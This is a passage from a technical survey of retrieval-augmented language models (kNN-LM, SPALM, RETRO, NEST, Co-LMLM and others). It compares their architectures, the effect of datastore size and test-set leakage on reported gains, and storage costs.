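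Yogatama and colleagues compared SPALM with a kNN-LM on three kinds of text. The kNN-LM's base model was Transformer-XL, a transformer that also attends to saved hidden states from the preceding text. All the models had 100 to 150 million parameters. The enwik8 results are in bits per character, the average loss per character in base-2 logarithms, and lower is again better.

| Test text | Transformer-XL | kNN-LM | SPALM |
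|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 19.1 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| WMT news (perplexity) | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| enwik8 (bits per character) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

A learned gate is not always better than a fixed λ. On WikiText-103, the kNN-LM had lower perplexity than SPALM, even with only four neighbours per token instead of the original method's 1,024. Blending SPALM's output with the kNN probabilities from the same four neighbours lowered perplexity further, to 17.6, so the gate had not used all the useful information in the neighbours.

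SPALM's strongest result is on news, but its advantage over the kNN-LM appeared only on the test articles, from December. On the validation articles, from November, the two methods were nearly equal, at 13.0 for SPALM and 13.1 for the kNN-LM. The kNN-LM's λ, tuned on the November articles, evidently fit the December ones poorly, while SPALM's gate could adjust to each context and needed no tuning on validation text.

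On enwik8, retrieval with a fixed λ was worse than no retrieval, even on the text used for tuning. The closest neighbour had the right next character 70% of the time, but the base model already predicts most characters well, and the smallest λ that Yogatama and colleagues tried was 0.05. SPALM's gate values on this text were mostly close to 1, so the neighbours usually had little effect, but they could still help complete a word such as "Egypt".

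These results suggest that adaptive weighting helps most when the neighbours' usefulness varies a lot or the test text differs from the tuning text. SPALM's results don't isolate its effect, because the model was also trained with the neighbours present and mixed vectors instead of probabilities. Drozdov and colleagues changed only λ, so their smaller gains are clearer evidence of the effect of adaptive weighting.

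SPALM also performs worse when it retrieves many neighbours. Its validation perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.9 with four neighbours and 18.4 with 16, probably because averaging more token vectors obscures the information in each.

### RETRO's cross-attention

SPALM adds retrieved neighbours after the last layer, and each contributes a single token. In RETRO, layers throughout most of the network attend to whole retrieved passages, so the model can use a name from the middle of a passage and evaluate whether it fits.

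RETRO first passes each retrieved 128-token passage through an encoder, a small two-layer bidirectional transformer. The encoder also attends to the main network's hidden states for the chunk that triggered the search, so the same passage can produce different vectors for different chunks. The encoder outputs one vector per token, so two passages produce 256 vectors.

The main network uses these vectors through cross-attention, which works like self-attention except that the information comes from another text. Let h be the hidden state at one position and y₁, y₂, … the encoder's vectors. In its simplest form, the step is

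$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_j a_j\, V y_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(Qh \cdot K y_j)}{\sum_i \exp(Qh \cdot K y_i)}$$

Q, K and V are matrices learned in training. Q turns the hidden state into a query, K turns each encoded token into a key, and V extracts the information to add. Comparing the query with the keys is a second nearest-neighbour comparison, but it covers a few hundred vectors instead of billions, and training shapes both the query and the keys. RETRO inserts this step between self-attention and the feed-forward network in every third layer, starting with the sixth.

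RETRO searches with a whole chunk of 64 tokens, so it predicts each chunk using only the neighbours of earlier chunks, and the first chunk uses none. Suppose the second chunk contains "the morning train from Marseille to Paris". A search with that chunk would probably return passages about Paris. If RETRO used them to predict "Paris", the prediction would depend on a query that already contained the answer. The search would also be impossible when RETRO writes new text, because the chunk would not yet exist.

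RETRO shifts its cross-attention by one position because each position predicts the next token. At position 64, it has processed all of the first chunk and predicts token 65, the first token of the second chunk. Positions 64 to 127 therefore attend to the first chunk's neighbours and predict the 64 tokens of the second chunk.

Each position attends directly to the neighbours of only one chunk, which keeps the computation proportional to the length of the text. Neighbours of earlier chunks still influence later predictions, because self-attention carries information forward from the positions that attended to them. For example, a passage retrieved for the first chunk can affect a prediction in the fifth.

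RETRO needs more training than a kNN-LM but adds relatively few parameters. Its encoder and cross-attention increase the smallest model by 30%, from 132 to 172 million parameters, and larger models by proportionally less. Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to transformers that had already been trained. They found that RETRO worked almost as well as an ordinary transformer when they turned retrieval off. With retrieval on, its results on the Pile were comparable to those of GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

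Researchers still use RETRO's architecture. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) keeps its 64-token chunks and cross-attention. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a question-answering model that also reads encoded chunks through cross-attention, but finds them by scoring them with attention queries from its own layers, without a separate retrieval network. Training this search adjusts only about 164,000 parameters, in the form of 64 special tokens added to the input and 272 weights that combine the scores from different parts of the network.

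### Memorizing Transformers

*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) also puts retrieval inside the network, but retrieves from earlier in the same document instead of from the training text. As the model reads a long document, it saves the keys and values that one of its attention layers computes. These values are vectors, not next tokens. At later positions, the layer searches the saved keys and attends to the 32 closest. The model empties the store at the start of each new document.

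In their main experiments, only the ninth of 12 layers had this access. The layer attends separately to the retrieved pairs and the recent text, then blends the two results:

$$V_a = g \odot V_m + (1-g) \odot V_c$$

V_m comes from the retrieved pairs and V_c from the recent text. Like kNN-LM's λ, the gate g is the same for every token, but training sets a separate value for each attention head. The heads are attention computations that run in parallel within the layer, and after training most of them relied almost entirely on the retrieved pairs.

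The table gives perplexities for three of the five kinds of text Wu and colleagues tested. "Plus previous segment" means the layers could also attend to keys and values from the segment just before the current one.

| Recent text, in tokens | Stored pairs | Mathematics papers | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 3.29 | 13.71 | 3.05 |
| 2,048 | None | 2.69 | 12.37 | 2.22 |
| 512 | 1,536 | 2.61 | 12.50 | 2.20 |
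| 512 | 8,192 | 2.49 | 12.29 | 2.09 |
| 2,048, plus previous segment | None | 2.42 | 11.88 | 2.10 |
| 2,048, plus previous segment | 65,000 | 2.26 | 11.37 | 1.80 |

The second and third rows are the most informative because they cover the same distance, as 512 recent tokens plus 1,536 stored pairs make 2,048 tokens. Retrieval in a single layer did about as well as full attention over that distance in every layer, so much of the gain over the first row comes from access to earlier tokens. The last two rows show that a large store still helps a model with a longer context, especially with code, where a function's definition can be far from its use.

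Wu and colleagues examined ten cases in which the model predicted the name of a lemma in a formal proof. In eight of them, the model had retrieved the body of that lemma from earlier in the document.

Unlike kNN-LM's keys, the stored keys can go out of date during training, because the parameters change while the model works through a long document. Wu and colleagues normalised the keys and queries to reduce the mismatch, but training with a very large store was still sometimes unstable, so they trained with a smaller store first and enlarged it afterwards. They also added retrieval to a billion-parameter model that had been trained without it. Further training for 4% of the original number of steps closed 85% of the gap to a model trained with retrieval from the start.

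### Copying passages with NEST

Retrieval can also supply several tokens at a time. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced NEST, which can copy a passage from the datastore into its answer. The copied passage becomes part of the context, so every layer can use it for later predictions.

NEST avoids storing a key for every token. It first finds 40 relevant passages with a conventional search, then computes keys for their tokens and runs a kNN-LM lookup on those alone. It divides the squared distances by the square root of the key length, which amounts to a temperature of 64 for keys of 4,096 numbers. If d_min and d_max are the distances of the closest and furthest retrieved neighbours, NEST gives the neighbours a weight of

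$$\lambda = 1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max} - \alpha}{s}\right)$$

The settings α and s were 0.3 and 0.1 in one of the main experiments. With these values, if the closest neighbour is a tenth as far away as the furthest, the ratio is 0.1 and λ is 0.88. If it is half as far away, the ratio is 0.5 and λ drops to 0.12. One weakness of this formula is that it compares the neighbours only with each other, so if all of them match the query equally well, the ratio is 1 and they get almost no weight.

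NEST chooses the next token from the blended probabilities. If λ is high enough, it finds the best-matching neighbour with that token and takes the words that follow in the source as a proposed continuation. It then checks the proposal one token at a time. It accepts token w with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(w)}{\gamma \max_{w'} p(w')}\right)$$

where p is the blended probability. With γ = 0.05, NEST always accepts a copied token that is at least one twentieth as likely as the most likely token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the passage and chooses a new token. If it accepts the whole passage, it continues copying from the same source.

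Li and colleagues compared NEST with a kNN-LM that used the same 40 passages, and with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which put three passages in the prompt. The table gives results for Llama-2-Chat 70B. The biography score measures how many of the stated facts the evidence supports, with a penalty for short answers. Word overlap compares a generated continuation of a Wikipedia article with the real one. The last column gives the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer, averaged over four sets of questions.

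| System | Biography score | Word overlap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.2 | 22.9 | 44.1 |
| kNN-LM | 36.1 | 26.1 | 44.9 |
| NEST | 41.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| Passages in the prompt | 52.9 | 40.5 | 49.9 |
| NEST and passages in the prompt | 59.2 | 40.2 | 49.8 |

NEST beat the kNN-LM on all three measures, but putting passages in the prompt worked better still, as one would expect if it helps for the whole network to process the retrieved text before answering. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Passages in the prompt made the answers to these questions worse, while NEST left them about as good as before.

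NEST can also link copied words to their source. In the biographies it generated with a 70B model, 59% of the tokens came from the datastore, in runs of seven on average. It generated them 1.8 times as fast as the base model because it can check a whole passage in one pass through the network. The base model's implementation had not been optimised for speed, so the advantage might be smaller in practice.

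### Drafts that leave the output unchanged

NEST's relaxed rule lets retrieved text change what the model writes, whereas DReSD uses retrieved text only as drafts to make the model faster. The model checks the drafts in a single pass and keeps the longest stretch that exactly matches what it would have written without them, so a bad neighbour can waste time but can't introduce an error.

Gritta and colleagues compared DReSD with REST, an earlier method that finds drafts by matching exact strings. With drafts of the same size, the model accepted 87% more draft tokens from DReSD than from REST on average. Generation was only 19% faster, partly because searching vectors takes longer than matching strings.

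With DReSD in its best configuration, the model answered coding requests 4.64 times as fast as it did alone, compared with 2.85 times with REST. The speed-up depends heavily on whose text is in the datastore. Averaged over four Llama 2 models, it was about 1.6 times with answers written by ChatGPT and about 3.2 times with each model's own answers, even though the second datastore was smaller. Fewer but longer drafts, three of 20 tokens each, accounted for the rest of the speed-up.

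All these figures are for greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely token. The largest speed-up was about 1.5 times on MT-Bench, a set of more general requests that the datastore covered less well. Drafting therefore suits predictable tasks where an operator can collect the model's own past answers.

### A model that decides when to search

The other token-level methods search at every token or every draft, but Co-LMLM (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) learns to search only when it needs a fact. It writes a special marker token, and the final hidden state at that position becomes the query. The search returns one short piece of text, such as a date or a name, which the system inserts after the marker. The model then continues writing with the fact in its context, where every layer can use it.

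Before training, other models mark the facts in the training text and write a question for each one. Training then has two goals. The first is ordinary next-token prediction, but the loss leaves out the tokens inside the marked facts, so training does little to make the model memorise them. The model still learns to predict the opening marker. The second goal is to make the hidden state at each marker similar to the model's hidden state for the matching question and different from those for other questions.

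To build the datastore, Feldman and colleagues run the trained model over the text and save the hidden state at each marker as a key, with the marked fact as its value. Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens yield about 240 million entries, or one for every 12 or 13 tokens, compared with one per token in a kNN-LM.

On Simple English Wikipedia articles, a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM had a perplexity of 10.5, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The table compares their scores on tests of factual knowledge and shows the effect of preventing Co-LMLM from searching.

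| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM's scores dropped without search, especially on T-REx, which shows that much of the knowledge was in the datastore rather than the parameters. But on biographies, it scored higher than the ordinary model even without search, so some of that improvement must come from its training.

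A version of Co-LMLM that also trained on web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, higher than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is designed to measure what models have stored in their parameters, but Co-LMLM could look up the answers, so its higher score doesn't mean that the small model has more facts stored in its parameters.

The model is still weak at deciding when to search. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before each answer, scores rose by up to 9.3 points. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, most errors came from retrieving the wrong fact and fewer from failing to search. The model rarely misused a correct fact it had retrieved.

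## How gains change with datastore size

A larger datastore is more likely to contain a context like the current one, and running a small model over text once usually takes much less compute than training on it. If perplexity keeps falling as the datastore grows, developers could put some of their text in a datastore instead of training on it. Some of the evidence for this is good, but leakage inflates some of the most striking figures.

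### Searching 3 billion tokens or training on them

Khandelwal and colleagues compared training on a text with retrieving from it. They trained two 247-million-parameter models, one on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on the full copy of about 3 billion tokens. Then they gave the first model a datastore made from the full copy.

| Training text | Datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
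| 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

Training on 30 times as much text lowered the loss by 0.26 per token, while searching that text instead lowered it by 0.36. So a model that trained on about 3% of the text and searched all of it predicted better than one that trained on all of it without searching.

The model trained on less data already had lower perplexity than the model trained on the full dataset when its datastore was a random sample of 1.6 billion entries, and its perplexity was still falling at 3 billion.

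The best λ rose with the datastore's size, as one would expect, since a larger datastore can supply better neighbours, which deserve more weight. A small datastore may have nothing closer to "She took the morning train from Marseille to" than other sentences about trains, while a large one may have several about trains from Marseille.

The comparison somewhat favours the datastore. A model with 247 million parameters has limited room for what it learns from 3 billion tokens, and Khandelwal and colleagues tuned only the number of training steps for the larger training set. A bigger model would probably have gained more from the extra text. They kept whole test articles out of the datastore but did not describe any filter for near copies, which become more common as a datastore grows. They did not report results for the model trained on all 3 billion tokens with the datastore added, so this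 experiment does not show how much the benefits of training on more text and of retrieval overlap.

### Relevance and size

Borgeaud and colleagues tested a much wider range of datastore sizes with RETRO. They trained an ordinary transformer on WikiText-103, added RETRO's retrieval layers, and trained only the new layers, using neighbours from Wikipedia. At test time they swapped in other datastores without further training. RETRO's largest datastore was built from MassiveText, a mixed collection of text.

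| System | Datastore | Tokens in datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | – | 22.96 |
| kNN-LM | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 19.54 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| RETRO | 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| RETRO | C4 (web pages) | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| RETRO | 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| RETRO | All of MassiveText | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

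With the same Wikipedia text, RETRO did slightly better than a kNN-LM that had over 60 times as many keys.

The two smallest RETRO datastores show that relevance can matter more than size. On WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, a datastore of 18 billion tokens sampled from MassiveText achieved only 64% of the reduction in loss that 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia did. Wikipedia makes up less than 1% of MassiveText, so if the larger datastore, a 1% sample, had the same proportions, it contained only about 0.13 billion tokens of Wikipedia, in ten languages.

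A large enough mixture can make up for this. The 10% sample would contain only about 1.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a third as many as the Wikipedia datastore, yet it lowered perplexity to 14.95. Some of that extra gain must come from useful text elsewhere on the web, though web pages that copy Wikipedia may also contribute.

A larger datastore does not help if none of its text resembles the test text. On two parts of the Pile, mathematics problems and chat logs from Ubuntu users, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters did no better than a model of similar size without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the neighbours were unhelpful, either because the datastore lacked suitable text or because the search failed to find it.

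### Leakage in the largest datastore

A perplexity of 3.92 means the model gave the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 26%, compared with 4% for the transformer without retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the low perplexity partly to test text that their filter missed. Passages from Wikipedia also appear on other websites, often inside longer pages, where a filter that compares whole documents can miss them.

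The table supports this explanation. Going from 1% to 10% of MassiveText lowered the loss by 0.31. The next tenfold increase lowered it by 1.34, more than four times as much, although one would normally expect a smaller improvement. Copies of test passages would produce this jump. If MassiveText contains one copy of a passage, a 10% random sample has a one in ten chance of including it, while the full collection always does.

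C4's result also looks suspicious. C4 is about the same size as the 10% sample, and their perplexities on the validation articles were similar, at 12.87 for C4 and 13.54 for the sample. On the test articles, C4's perplexity was much lower, at 10.23 against 14.95. Every other system in the table did worse on the test articles than on the validation articles. C4 may contain copies of a few test articles.

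Shao, He and colleagues later confirmed in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) that the filter was too weak. To catch near-identical text, they also had to remove any document that shared 32 consecutive tokens with the test text.

### RETRO's overlap-filtered loss

Borgeaud and colleagues also measured how much their models benefit from leaks that remain. They cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten nearest training chunks for each. For a test chunk C of m tokens, let s be the length of the longest unbroken run of tokens that also appears in one of those neighbours. The overlap is then r(C) = s/m, from 0 for no shared tokens to 1 for a complete copy. They computed the loss only on chunks whose overlap is at most some limit α:

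$$\text{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)}$$

Here ℓ(C) is the chunk's total loss in bits and N(C) is its length in bytes. With α = 1, this is the ordinary loss on the whole test text. With α = 0.125, it covers only chunks that share at most eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours.

On C4 and WikiText-103, the loss fell as the overlap limit α rose, both for ordinary transformers and for RETRO, because both had trained on text that overlapped with the test set. It fell more steeply for RETRO, which can copy from a retrieved passage. But RETRO still had the lower loss at α = 0.125. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explains only a modest part of RETRO's gains, and that the model can also generalise from neighbours it can't simply copy.

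The first conclusion is reasonable for long copies. The second is weaker, because copying even a few tokens can help. If a neighbour and the test chunk both contain the name "Publishers Weekly", the chunk easily passes the filter, and copying the name could account for most of the improvement.

### How much of the gain comes from shared tokens

In the version of RETRO that Norlund and colleagues rebuilt, with 52 billion tokens of text, retrieval lowered the loss by 42% on code but by only 3% on Wikipedia. They examined individual tokens instead of whole chunks. They grouped the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with that token, also appeared in a neighbour, with zero for a token that appeared in none. For each group, they added up how much retrieval changed the loss.

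Nearly all of the reduction in loss came from tokens that the neighbours contained. For tokens with no overlap, retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall. For overlapping runs of three or more tokens, it almost never made them worse, and for runs of five, the average loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Norlund and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that RETRO generalises from its neighbours.

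They may go too far, because two retrieved passages contain 256 tokens and a model still has to select which of them comes next. Correctly predicting a name because it occurs in a passage can therefore take more than mechanical copying. In a kNN-LM, the gain comes from shared tokens by definition, since a neighbour can raise only the probability of its own next token. The result does rule out, at least for a small RETRO, much benefit from passages that are merely about the same subject.

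If shared tokens matter most, a search that looks for them should work better than one that compares vectors. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023) tested this with BM25, a standard method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The experiment changed only the search, keeping the trained model and the stored text the same.

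| Search | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 |
| Vectors | 10.87 |
| Vectors, with the best 1,000 results re-ranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

The choice of search evidently matters a great deal, even with a fixed datastore. Re-ranking achieved only about a fifth of BM25's additional improvement, because the vector search had missed most of the useful chunks. Only 22% of BM25's top four chunks were among the vector search's best 1,000. A better search of the existing datastore may therefore provide some of the improvement that seems to require a larger one.

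Overlap also affects how well RETRO learns to use its neighbours. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) describes ten versions of a model with 345 million parameters, not counting its retrieval layers. During training, each version received only neighbours that shared fewer than a set number of tokens with the 64-token query chunk. At test time, all ten received ordinary neighbours.

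Raising the limit on shared tokens made almost no difference until it reached 32. Above that, perplexity dropped sharply, and with enough training all the versions with higher limits reached about the same low level. The versions with lower limits never learned to use retrieval well, and they also answered fewer questions correctly when given relevant passages. The shared tokens need not be consecutive, so many of the 32 would be common words and punctuation.

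The researchers then replaced one in four retrieved chunks with another language model's paraphrase of the query chunk. This increased the overlap, and training needed about 40% less data. A kNN-LM has no such threshold, because it doesn't have to learn to use its neighbours.

### A trillion tokens and ordinary models

The more recent studies of datastore size use retrieval-augmented generation, which adds the retrieved passages to the base model's prompt and uses no hidden-state keys or λ.

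Shao and colleagues built a public datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, 83% of it general web pages and the rest from sources such as books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code. They put the three best 256-word passages in the prompt.

Building a separate index for each datastore size would have taken too much computation, so they searched the full datastore once and saved a long list of results for each query. To simulate a datastore one tenth as large, they kept each result with a probability of one tenth and used the best three that remained. If they had sampled the whole datastore in the same way and then searched it, they would very probably have found the same three.

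Perplexity on web text and scientific papers kept falling as the datastore grew to its full 1.4 trillion tokens. Accuracy on factual questions also rose. With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on two factual question sets. The table shows the smaller model's results using the best single-source datastore and using all sources combined. Natural Questions contains real search-engine queries, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

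| Test | No retrieval | Best single source | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.1 | 72.9 (Wikipedia) | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 26.6 | 34.6 (Wikipedia) | 34.6 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 45.8 | 48.3 (Wikipedia or books) | 49.3 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 36.6 | 39.8 (books) | 39.4 |
| Mixed web text (perplexity) | 4.09 | 3.87 (scientific papers) | 3.50 |
| Scientific papers (perplexity) | 7.18 | 6.64 (scientific papers) | 6.57 |

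Natural Questions shows the effect of relevance most clearly. Its answers come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was one of the sources, so a datastore built from that source alone already suited the task. Adding over a trillion tokens from other sources neither improved nor reduced accuracy. A developer who doesn't know which source will suit a question can therefore store all of them with little risk to accuracy.

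When Shao and colleagues reduced leakage by removing every passage that shared a run of eight tokens with the text to be predicted, most of the gain in perplexity disappeared, but accuracy on Natural Questions hardly changed. The steep drops in perplexity with large datastores, including the one from 22.96 to 3.92, are therefore weaker evidence of usefulness than they appear.

### Retrieval as a multiple of training compute

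Shao and colleagues' base models were trained on different collections from those in the datastore, so a gain could come from text the models had not seen in training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) used the same public collections for pre-training and retrieval. The collections contain about 1.2 trillion tokens, four fifths of them from web pages, with smaller amounts from scientific papers, mathematics, Wikipedia and questions on online forums.

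The experiment used five models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For every test question, a small embedding network found the 100 closest documents, a second small network re-ranked them, and the model received the best of them in its prompt.

Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the five models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much training compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score with retrieval. The last column is this estimate divided by the compute actually used.

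| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 1.57 trillion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average multiple is 4.86, but the downward trend matters more for anyone building a large model: from the second model on, each larger model gained less. The largest model's multiple is also the least certain, because it relies on extending the fitted curve to almost three times the compute of any model trained in the study. The multiples count only training compute, not the compute used to search and to read longer prompts.

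Leakage of test questions explains little of these gains. Fang and colleagues found 14% of the MMLU questions in their collections, but removing every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with a question barely changed the results.

Most of the benefit came from text the models had already trained on. A datastore built from exactly the text used to train the smallest model raised its MMLU accuracy from 48.7% to 58.6%. This was 83% of the improvement from the full datastore, so ordinary training had evidently left much of the text's value unused. The first kNN-LM result suggested the same.

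Relevance also mattered more than size in a separate experiment. Fang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, most of them answerable from Wikipedia. With a popular copy of Wikipedia from June 2025 as the datastore, the model answered 59.1% correctly. With their own copy from the same month, which preserved more of the tables and fact boxes, it answered 69.0%. Adding all their other collections, more than a trillion tokens, raised accuracy to 73.7%. Adding only the non-Wikipedia pages that the question writers had cited raised it to 85.2% instead. No developer could know those pages in advance, but the result shows that a large web crawl can still lack much of the relevant information.

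### A loss formula for training and retrieval

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately varied model size, the amount of training text and the size of the datastore. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Their datastores contained up to 20 billion tokens of the same kind of text, either held out from training or reused from it. They gave the model five retrieved passages in its prompt and measured its loss on the correct answers to nine sets of questions.

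Let n be the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. Their formula for the loss is

$$L = A\,n^{-a} + B\,d^{-b} + L_0 - C\,n^{-\delta}\left(\frac{d/n}{10}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

The first three terms describe a model without retrieval. Its loss falls towards a floor L₀, with diminishing returns, as the model and its training set grow. The last term is the reduction in loss from retrieval. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training per parameter gain more. Singh and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each set of questions, and both exponents were positive for seven of the nine sets.

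Almost all of the benefit came from the first part of the datastore. In a typical case, a datastore with one token per parameter (a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model) gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed. In the fitted formula, the gain grows almost as slowly with datastore size. The constant η ended at the highest value they allowed, a million, and at that value a datastore of 20 billion tokens reduces the loss only 22% more than one of a billion.

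For models with at least 728 million parameters, reused text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from held-out text. The 83% from Fang and colleagues' smallest model is within this range. The advantage of held-out text was largest for models with little training and mostly approached zero as training increased.

### The threshold near five training tokens per parameter

Singh and colleagues also asked how many training tokens each datastore token can replace. Suppose a model with a billion parameters has trained on 10 billion tokens. With a datastore of a billion tokens, it reaches a loss that would otherwise have required training on 3 billion more tokens, so each datastore token replaces three training tokens.

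Across their models, this number rose with the amount of training. Below about five training tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), retrieval was a poor substitute for more training. Above that threshold, each datastore token replaced several training tokens. All of Fang and colleagues' models, at about 20 tokens per parameter, are well above it.

Retrieval starts to help before the threshold. It usually reduces loss most when a model has had little training, but at that stage more training reduces loss even more. Later, an extra billion training tokens reduces loss so little that even a small gain from retrieval matches the gain from several billion more tokens.

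The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on reading amounts of training text off fitted curves. Where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in training text. At ten training tokens per parameter, the estimates range from about one training token replaced per datastore token on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, to over 1,200 on CommonsenseQA. The calculation also compares only numbers of tokens, not compute. Singh and colleagues computed the datastore's vectors with an 8-billion-parameter network, and for their smallest model this took 12 times as much compute as training the model.

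Which models gain most from retrieval depends on the measure. Smaller and less trained models gained more on most tests when measured by loss on the correct answer, but larger and more trained models gained more in accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests. A passage about the right subject can make several of the choices more likely at once, and a weak model may be unable to use the passage to tell them apart. Shao and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU, where their weaker models scored close to chance even with the datastore.

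### What carries over to hidden-state keys

Reusing training text also helps in kNN-LM, where the benefit first appeared, and relevant text matters there too, but the specific numbers don't carry over. A model that reads a passage can combine it with the question, which probably explains why retrieval raised the high-school physics accuracy of Fang and colleagues' smallest model by 17 points. A kNN-LM can't do this, so there is no reason to expect it to achieve the same compute multiples.

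The flattening at one datastore token per parameter doesn't seem to carry over to kNN-LMs either. Khandelwal and colleagues' datastore of 1.6 billion entries had about 6.5 per parameter. It brought perplexity below 15.17, which corresponds to 72% of the reduction in loss that the full datastore achieved, so as much as a quarter of the benefit may have come from the last 1.4 billion entries. The difference between the tasks would explain this. Answering a question takes one fact, which a few good passages can supply, while a kNN-LM has to find useful neighbours for every token of an article, including rare names and phrases that occur only a handful of times in billions of tokens.

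None of these studies extended a hidden-state datastore to a trillion tokens.

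## Storage, search time and ways to reduce them

Before a base model can use a datastore, the model has to encode the stored text and a search library has to build an index of the keys. Both steps happen once. After that, a server has to hold the result for as long as the system runs, and every lookup takes time. For a kNN-LM, search time is the biggest problem, and storage becomes another once the datastore covers billions of tokens.

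### Encoding the text and building the index

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as encoding, and most of that computation goes into working out how to change the parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues used windows of 3,072 tokens and gave every token at least 1,536 tokens of context, so their model had to process WikiText-103 about twice. This took roughly two thirds as much computation as one training pass over the text.

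Building the index of 103 million entries took about two hours on a single CPU. The time grows in proportion to the number of entries, so 3 billion entries would take about 58 hours, and the 207 billion entries of the deduplicated Pile would take about five and a half months. The work is easy to divide among many machines.

### Storage

The original kNN-LM keys have 1,024 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the keys for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia take up 16.4 terabytes. Borgeaud and colleagues report 15 terabytes, presumably in units of 2⁴⁰ bytes. RETRO needs 215 gigabytes for the same text because it stores one key per 64-token chunk rather than one per token. Borgeaud and colleagues conclude that token-level datastores can't scale to trillions of tokens.

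The comparison uses uncompressed keys, but kNN-LM searches keys compressed to 64-byte codes and needs the full keys only to recompute distances. The table also includes these codes, but excludes the few bytes that store each entry's next token and index number.

| Stored text | Full token keys | 64-byte token codes | RETRO, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4 billion tokens | 16.4 TB | 0.26 TB | 0.215 TB |
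| MassiveText, 1.79 trillion tokens | 7,340 TB | 115 TB | 93 TB |

When its keys are compressed into codes, a token-level datastore is only slightly larger than RETRO's. RETRO's figures work out to over 3,000 bytes per chunk, so its keys are evidently uncompressed, and codes would shrink them too. Chunk-level datastores therefore keep most of their size advantage, but a kNN-LM datastore for Wikipedia can fit in the memory of one large server if it uses approximate distances.

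Published datastore sizes vary even for the same text. He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, put the WikiText-103 datastore at 200 gigabytes, with two bytes per number. *MLP Memory* (2025) cites that paper but gives nearly 500 gigabytes with GPT-2 small. Each of that model's keys has only 768 numbers, so even at four bytes per number, the keys for 103 million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, which doesn't account for the higher figure.

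Newer models tend to have longer keys. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, built a datastore with Mistral-7B, whose keys have 4,096 numbers. They used two bytes per number and four for the next token, so n positions with d numbers per key take

$$(2d + 4)\,n \text{ bytes}$$

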